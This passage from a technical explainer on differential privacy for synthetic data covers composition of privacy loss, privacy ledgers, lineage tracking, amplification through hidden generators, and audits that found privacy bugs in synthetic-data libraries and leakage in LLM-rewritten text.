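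Corrections that use the raw data can be safe if the producer counts their privacy loss toward the total. *Post-processing Private Synthetic Data for Improving Utility on Selected Measures* (Wang, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to improve a finished synthetic dataset by resampling its rows. If 40% of the synthetic rows say "yes" but a noisy measurement of the real data gives 30%, the method gives each "yes" row a weight of 0.75 and each "no" row a weight of about 1.17. It can match many measures at once, such as all the correlations between columns.

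This method measures the raw data again, so the post-processing theorem doesn't cover it, even though the paper's title calls it post-processing. Wang and colleagues prove that if the dataset is (ε, δ)-DP and the new measurements are (ε_post, δ_post)-DP, the corrected dataset is (ε + ε_post, δ + δ_post)-DP. For example, correcting a (2, 10⁻⁶)-DP dataset with (0.5, 10⁻⁷)-DP measurements gives a (2.5, 1.1 × 10⁻⁶)-DP dataset.

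### More private data and new copies

A model trained on DP data may later be fine-tuned on other private records. If the fine-tuning isn't DP, people in the new records have no DP guarantee, but people who are only in the first dataset keep theirs. If it is DP, the privacy parameters of the two guarantees add up for anyone in both datasets.

Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a model on DP synthetic restaurant reviews, then fine-tunes it with DP on a second set of real ones. No review appears in both sets, so a search for duplicates finds nothing, but the same customers may have written reviews in both. Each step has a user-level guarantee of ε, so a customer whose reviews are used in both is protected only at 2ε.

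Sampling more rows from a generator already fitted with DP adds no privacy loss, but fitting the generator again on the raw data adds the full privacy loss of another fit, even if the producer discards the first version after comparing the two.

Privacy loss also adds up across regular releases. Suppose a company publishes a synthetic dataset every month at ε = 2 and limits the number of records per customer each month. Each release is then 2-DP for one customer's data from that month. A customer who is active all year has a total loss of up to ε = 24 under basic composition. If the mechanism uses Gaussian noise and the producer tracks ρ, the total is about ε = 7.5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. A customer who appears in only one month still has ε = 2.

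### The ledger

A data owner can record these privacy losses in a ledger, with one entry for each time a step reads the raw data. The table shows this for one respondent whose record the agency uses in every step.

| Step | Reads the raw data? | Cost | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the value ranges from a public codebook | No | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Fit a generator and release the dataset | Yes | (2, 10⁻⁶) | (2, 10⁻⁶) |
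| Train 20 models on the dataset | No | 0 | (2, 10⁻⁶) |
| Choose between two models with a noisy comparison | Yes | (0.5, 0) | (2.5, 10⁻⁶) |
| Sample more rows from the same generator | No | 0 | (2.5, 10⁻⁶) |
| Fit the generator again and release a second copy | Yes | (2, 10⁻⁶) | (4.5, 2 × 10⁻⁶) |

Basic composition allows each step to depend on earlier results, so the agency may decide on the second copy after seeing how the first performed. If both copies use Gaussian noise and the agency tracks ρ for them, the total ε falls to about 3.4 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

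The published model, which depends on the first copy and the noisy comparison, is (2.5, 10⁻⁶)-DP and remains so after the second release. The model and both copies together are (4.5, 2 × 10⁻⁶)-DP. The agency should say which guarantee it is claiming. A single unprotected step, such as deleting synthetic rows that match raw ones, has no finite ε, so no total is valid for the people it affects.

### A checklist

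The contractor can put these questions to the producer in the order in which a project runs.

| Stage | Question | An answer that keeps the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Where did the ranges, categories or vocabulary come from? | A public source, or a DP step with its own ε |
| Preparation | Did the software delete, fill in or rescale records using other people's records? | No, or the producer has a proven bound for the combined steps |
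| Fitting | How many runs and settings did the producer try? | The stated ε covers all of them |
| Fitting | Does the training code match the accounting? | Records don't affect one another's gradients, and the batches are drawn as the analysis assumes |
| Release | Did anyone compare the synthetic rows with raw ones before release? | No, or the comparison had noise and an entry in the ledger |
| Model selection | Which records decided the winner? | Public or DP data, or raw data with a noisy comparison |
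| Deployment | Does a filter check the model's answers against raw records? | No |
| Later work | Has anyone fine-tuned the model or released another copy? | The ledger includes it for everyone whose data was used again |

The contractor can answer the questions about its own model selection and deployment, but only the producer knows what happened before the release.

### Tracking where data came from

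A ledger works only if staff know that two datasets came from the same people. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues therefore recommend lineage tracking, which means recording the source of each DP dataset and how the producer made it. For every dataset, they advise keeping:

- a reference to the original sensitive dataset
- the privacy unit
- the method and the full details of the guarantee
- every language-model checkpoint used to make it, with that checkpoint's own history
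- for user-level guarantees, the IDs of the contributing users and the maximum number of examples per user

When the guarantee is example-level, the owner can keep the original dataset for comparison. If the owner has to delete that dataset, it can instead build each release from data from a separate period and record the dates.

Before making a new dataset, the owner checks whether the same people's data went into any related dataset or any dataset used to train the checkpoint it plans to use. Suppose a company trains a general language model partly on synthetic data made from January's customer data, then fine-tunes it with DP on February's customer data to produce new synthetic data. The fine-tuning analysis treats the starting model as fixed, but that model already contains some information about customers active in both months.

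The list of user IDs can be more sensitive than the synthetic data. If the original dataset contained medical histories, the list shows who was a patient, so the owner has to protect it like the raw records. Keeping the list also conflicts with the aim of deleting everything after release.

Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues call for pragmatism about how many uses of a person's data a guarantee has to cover, and for a precise statement of which uses it does cover. They don't expect owners to give one guarantee across every service and company, which would be impossibly hard to meet. It is also still unclear how much the real risk grows when the formal ε values add up.

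## Measuring how much the finished model leaks

The ε that a model inherits from its dataset is an upper limit, and the model's real ε can be much lower. In the three-person example, the dataset had ε = 1.10 and the majority-vote model had ε = 0.79. The gap can arise because training discards information, the accounting overstates the privacy loss, or attackers see less than the proof assumes. An analyst can bound the real ε from above by proving a smaller limit, or from below by attacking the system and measuring how well the attack works.

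### An attacker who chooses the generator's inputs

A synthetic dataset usually inherits its privacy guarantee from the generator, so the guarantee holds even against someone who has the generator's parameters. An owner who publishes only the synthetic records might therefore expect a smaller ε. Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on linear regression in *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data*.

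Their generator multiplies each of its d input numbers by a parameter and adds up the results. The sum is a synthetic record, or one column of it. The owner fits the parameters to the raw data, then adds Gaussian noise to each one.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the noise added to each has a standard deviation of 1, and the target's data moves them by 0.6 and 0.8, a total distance of 1. An attacker who sees both noised parameters can guess whether the target's data was used and be right 69% of the time, up from 50%. If the attacker instead sees only one synthetic record but can choose the input, they can enter 0.6 and 0.8. The target's data then moves the output by 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and the noise in the output also has a variance of 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the attacker is right 69% of the time, as often as with the whole model.

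If each record has several columns, one input may extract less for a particular pair of neighbouring datasets. But every input extracts everything for some pair, so the guarantee can't improve. The researchers found the same for models trained with noisy gradient descent until they stop changing. Hiding the parameters therefore doesn't lower ε if outsiders can choose the generator's inputs, for example through a public interface.

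### Records from hidden random inputs

When the published records are instead made from random inputs that stay secret, each record in the one-column case is a random number centred on zero. The target's data changes only its spread, which depends on the length of the parameter vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

The table gives an example with 100 parameters, noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a target whose data lengthens the parameter vector by 1. It shows how often the best attacker, starting at 50%, correctly tells whether the target's data was used.

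| Length without and with the target | From the noised parameters | From one record | From unlimited records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 69% | 50% | 54% |
| 10 and 11 | 69% | 51% | 66% |
| 100 and 101 | 69% | 50% | 69% |

A single record reveals almost nothing about the spread. For a few records, Pierquin and colleagues estimate that the Rényi divergence is about mk/(2(d − k)) times that of the model, where m is the number of records, k the number of columns and d the number of parameters per column. With 1,000 parameters per column, five records of ten columns would leak about 2.5% as much as the model. The estimate is for large d, and they acknowledge that its practical impact is limited.

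With unlimited records, an attacker can measure the spread exactly but still can't reconstruct the model, as Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2026) proved in *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release*. With one column, the spread gives the length of the noised parameter vector but not its direction. Noise in all 100 parameters blurs that length, so a small change in a short vector is hard to detect. With several columns, the attacker learns the length of each column's parameter vector and the angles between them, but not their overall orientation, because rotating all the vectors together would leave the distribution of the records unchanged.

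For small changes in the parameters, the divergence from unlimited records is at most about

2R² / (2R² + d − 1)

times that of the model. R is the larger of the two parameter lengths before noise, measured in standard deviations of the noise. With d = 100, this factor is 2% for R = 1, 67% for R = 10 and 99.5% for R = 100. It doesn't depend on the number of records or columns.

The 2026 paper also proves a looser bound for changes of any size. With d = 100, R = 1 and α = 2, a change of one standard deviation gives a divergence of at most 0.50, compared with 1.0 for the model. For a change of 0.1 standard deviations, the bound is 0.028, which is worse than the limit of 0.010 inherited from the model.

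None of this improves the worst-case guarantee. If nothing limits the length of the parameter vector, some pairs of neighbouring datasets produce vectors so long that unlimited records reveal as much as the parameters do, as in the last row of the table. To claim a smaller ε, the owner must limit the vector's length for every possible dataset, for example by shrinking overlong vectors before adding the noise.

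### Why deep generators can't claim the gain yet

If an owner meets these conditions and publishes records from a linear generator, a model trained on those records also has the smaller privacy loss, by post-processing. This guarantee holds for any inputs users give the model, but only while the generator and its random inputs stay hidden. If the owner later publishes the generator, the guarantee weakens to the generator's full ε.

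Most owners use deep networks, for which nobody can calculate the divergence. The 2026 team therefore attacked variational autoencoders, which learn to turn a short list of random numbers into a record. They trained these networks with DP-SGD on tiny tables with three yes/no columns, with and without a target record. The attack's success soon levelled off as the number of published records grew. The plateau was lower when the list of random numbers was longer, as the linear theory would suggest.

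Until someone proves a smaller privacy bound for deep generators, the owner has to claim the generator's full ε for the records it produces and for every model trained on them.

### How an audit works

A privacy audit uses an attack to find a lower bound on ε. Suppose a producer's generator counts the people in each occupation, adds Laplace noise to each count and writes that many rows. The producer claims ε = 1, which requires noise of scale 1, but a bug the auditor doesn't know about has halved the scale, so the real ε is 2.

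1. The auditor makes two neighbouring datasets that differ in one planted record, the only lighthouse keeper.
2. The auditor runs the generator 1,000 times on each dataset, with fresh noise every time.
3. For each run, the auditor looks at the noisy count of lighthouse keepers and guesses that the record was there if the count is above 1.
4. The guess is "there" in 500 of the 1,000 runs with the record and in 68 of the 1,000 runs without it. To allow for chance, the auditor computes 95% confidence limits. The hit rate could be as low as 46.9%, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 8.5%.
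5. DP requires the hit rate to be at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate, plus δ. Here δ = 0, so ε must be at least ln(0.469/0.085) ≈ 1.7.

The result refutes the claim of ε = 1. In general, if a and b are the upper confidence limits on the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, the audit's lower bound on ε is the largest of ln((1 − b − δ)/a), ln((1 − a − δ)/b) and zero.

With the correct noise, the auditor would expect about 184 false alarms, and the bound would be about 0.8, which is consistent with ε = 1. An audit can refute a claimed ε but can't prove it, because a generator with a real ε of 5 could also produce a bound of 0.8 if the auditor planted the wrong record or used a weak attack.

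The number of runs also limits what an audit can find. Even if the attack never makes a mistake in 1,000 runs on each dataset, the lower bound on ε is only about 5.6, so a generator that copies its raw data would pass this audit if the producer claimed ε = 6. To refute a claim of ε = 10, an auditor with a perfect attack would need about 81,000 runs on each dataset. *What do you want from theory alone?* (Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2024) gives the practical requirement as millions of runs, though far fewer are enough if the mechanism is known to use Gaussian noise.

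Auditors can run the whole pipeline many times, including the contractor's training, and treat the finished model as its output. If the audit's lower bound on the model's ε exceeds the ε claimed for the dataset, either the claim was wrong or a later step used the raw data. The contractor can't do this audit alone, because it requires running the producer's mechanism on chosen records. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues therefore consider auditing a crucial step for the producer before anyone uses or shares the data.

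### What audits of generators found

Annamalai and colleagues audited six implementations of three well-known generators for tables. For each experiment they trained 10,000 generators, using 6,000 to develop the attack, 2,000 to choose its threshold and 2,000 to measure its errors. This took between 35 minutes and 14 hours on a 32-core server, depending on the software.

The results depended heavily on what the attacker could see. For one version of MST with a claimed ε of 4, the best attack that used only the synthetic rows gave a bound of zero, while an attack that also used the generator's internal noisy counts gave a bound of 3.10. The first bound was zero because the attack was too weak to detect the leakage.

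A distance test like those synthetic-data companies use did even worse. It found 7 violations in 24 experiments, while an attack based on many counts from the synthetic table found 16. In the nine cases it missed, the distance test did hardly better than guessing, while the other attack distinguished the two datasets almost perfectly.

Four of the six implementations leaked through value ranges or categories that they read from the raw data. The audits also exposed less obvious bugs:

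- An old version of DataSynthesizer, a public package, used too little noise. With a claimed ε of 1, the audit measured 2.03, and with a claimed ε of 2, it measured 3.92. At a claimed ε of 10 it detected nothing, because that was beyond the highest value it could measure.
- A generator in the Synthcity library reused the same random seed, so its noise was the same in every run.
- An entry to a NIST competition, which expert reviewers had approved, stopped training at a point that depended on the exact number of records. With a claimed ε of 0.1 and a batch size of 1, the audit measured 35.8, a figure that relies on a formula for Gaussian noise.

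PATE-GAN, a popular synthetic data generator, trains its networks on noisy votes from teacher models. In *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) audited six public implementations, including three released by some or all of PATE-GAN's inventors. All six leaked more than their claimed privacy guarantees allowed. The researchers also found 19 privacy violations in the code. Two implementations had no teachers, trained a single network on all the data, and didn't track the privacy loss. Four didn't divide the data properly among the teachers, although the noise is scaled on the assumption that each record can influence only one vote.

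None of the six implementations matched the accuracy reported in the original paper. So published proofs and accuracy figures are weak evidence about the software a producer ran.

### How close an audit can get

When the attack is strong and the code is correct, an audit can measure nearly as much leakage as the theory allows. In *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026) used a table of ten identical rows, [0, 0, 0], and planted one row, [1, 1, 1]. They trained 5,000 generators with the planted row and 5,000 without it, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.01. The attacker saw 50 synthetic rows and the noisy counts from each generator.

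The audit measured leakage by μ, the distance between two bell curves of standard deviation 1 that are as hard to tell apart as training with and without a given record. The software's privacy accounting implied μ = 0.45, and the audit found at least 0.43. Earlier audits at ε = 1 had found a lower bound of zero, partly because they used an unstable method to choose the attack's threshold.

The comparison also shows that the stated ε was too high, because the software uses a conservative formula to convert ε into an amount of noise. A direct conversion would allow μ ≈ 0.53, so the generator adds more noise than the stated ε requires. At δ = 0.01, μ = 0.45 corresponds to ε ≈ 0.8, and that lower ε also applies to every model trained on the output.

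This audit tested only the noise, not the step in which MST and AIM privately choose which counts to measure, because the researchers fixed those counts in advance. They used an implementation from the dpmm library, which they believed had no known privacy violations. At about the same time, another team found one in how the library's AIM code handles value ranges.

### Auditing the code from inside

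In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, that team (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) checked the program's intermediate steps. Their tool runs the program on one dataset and records the output of every noise step. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset, starting from the same random state, and replaces each noise step's output with the recorded one. Everything outside the noise steps should be identical in both runs. If it isn't, raw data has reached a part of the program that should never use it.

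The tool also checks whether the noise is large enough. Suppose a program doubles a count before adding noise but declares a sensitivity of 1. On tables of three and four rows, the inputs to the noise step are 6 and 8. They differ by 2, so the declared sensitivity is wrong. Finding this error takes only two runs, while an attack on the final output might need thousands.

Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. Several were in software that makes synthetic data.

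| Software | Fault in the version tested |
|---|---|
| Synthcity (PrivBayes) | The noise drops to zero at one setting |
| Private-PGM (JAM) | The code underestimates how far one changed record can move a score |
| MOSTLY AI | Two mechanisms can run on the same column, but the software counts the ε of only one |
| dpmm (AIM and PrivBayes) | The code reads the value ranges from the raw data if the user doesn't supply them |

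The tool found no violations in several other libraries, including Google's and OpenDP's, or in the MST and AIM code of Private-PGM. This doesn't prove that the code is correct, because, as the researchers point out, a bug may appear only with datasets they didn't try or only in rare random events. They also stopped testing each implementation at its first bug, so the faulty ones may contain more.

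### Auditing a single dataset

Thousands of runs are impractical when the generator is a large language model. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, audit synthetic text from a single run without planting any records. They assign each person's record to the training data or a control group with equal probability. After generating the text, they search it for rare details, such as a phone number that belongs to only one person across both groups, and count how many come from each group.

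Matches with the control group are coincidences, since the generator was not trained on those people's records. If the generator learned nothing from the training group, about half the matches should come from each group. If it is ε-DP, the training group's expected share is at most 1/(1 + e^−ε), or 73% for ε = 1.

In one test, the researchers asked Google's Gemini model to rewrite job postings without personal information. The new text still contained 121 rare personal details, 116 from the training group and 5 from the control group. After allowing for chance, they put the training group's share at 84% or more, which means ε is at least 1.6.

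They also fine-tuned a small language model on invented financial documents. Without DP, its text contained 763 rare personal details, 492 from the training group and 271 from the control group. With DP-SGD at ε = 10, it contained 26, 15 from the training group and 11 from the control group. The lower bound on ε was zero for all the DP-SGD data they tested.

That zero doesn't verify the claim of ε = 10, which would allow 99.995% of the matches to come from the training group. Even if all 26 matches had come from that group, the audit couldn't have refuted the claim. The result also covers only the kinds of detail the auditors looked for. When Gemini rewrote comments from *New York Times* readers, a search for personal details found no evidence of a leak, but a comparison of meanings gave a lower bound of 5.3 on ε. Amin and colleagues still consider it informative when an audit fails to refute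 a small ε, provided the audit finds few matches and tests for the kinds of leak that worry the owner.
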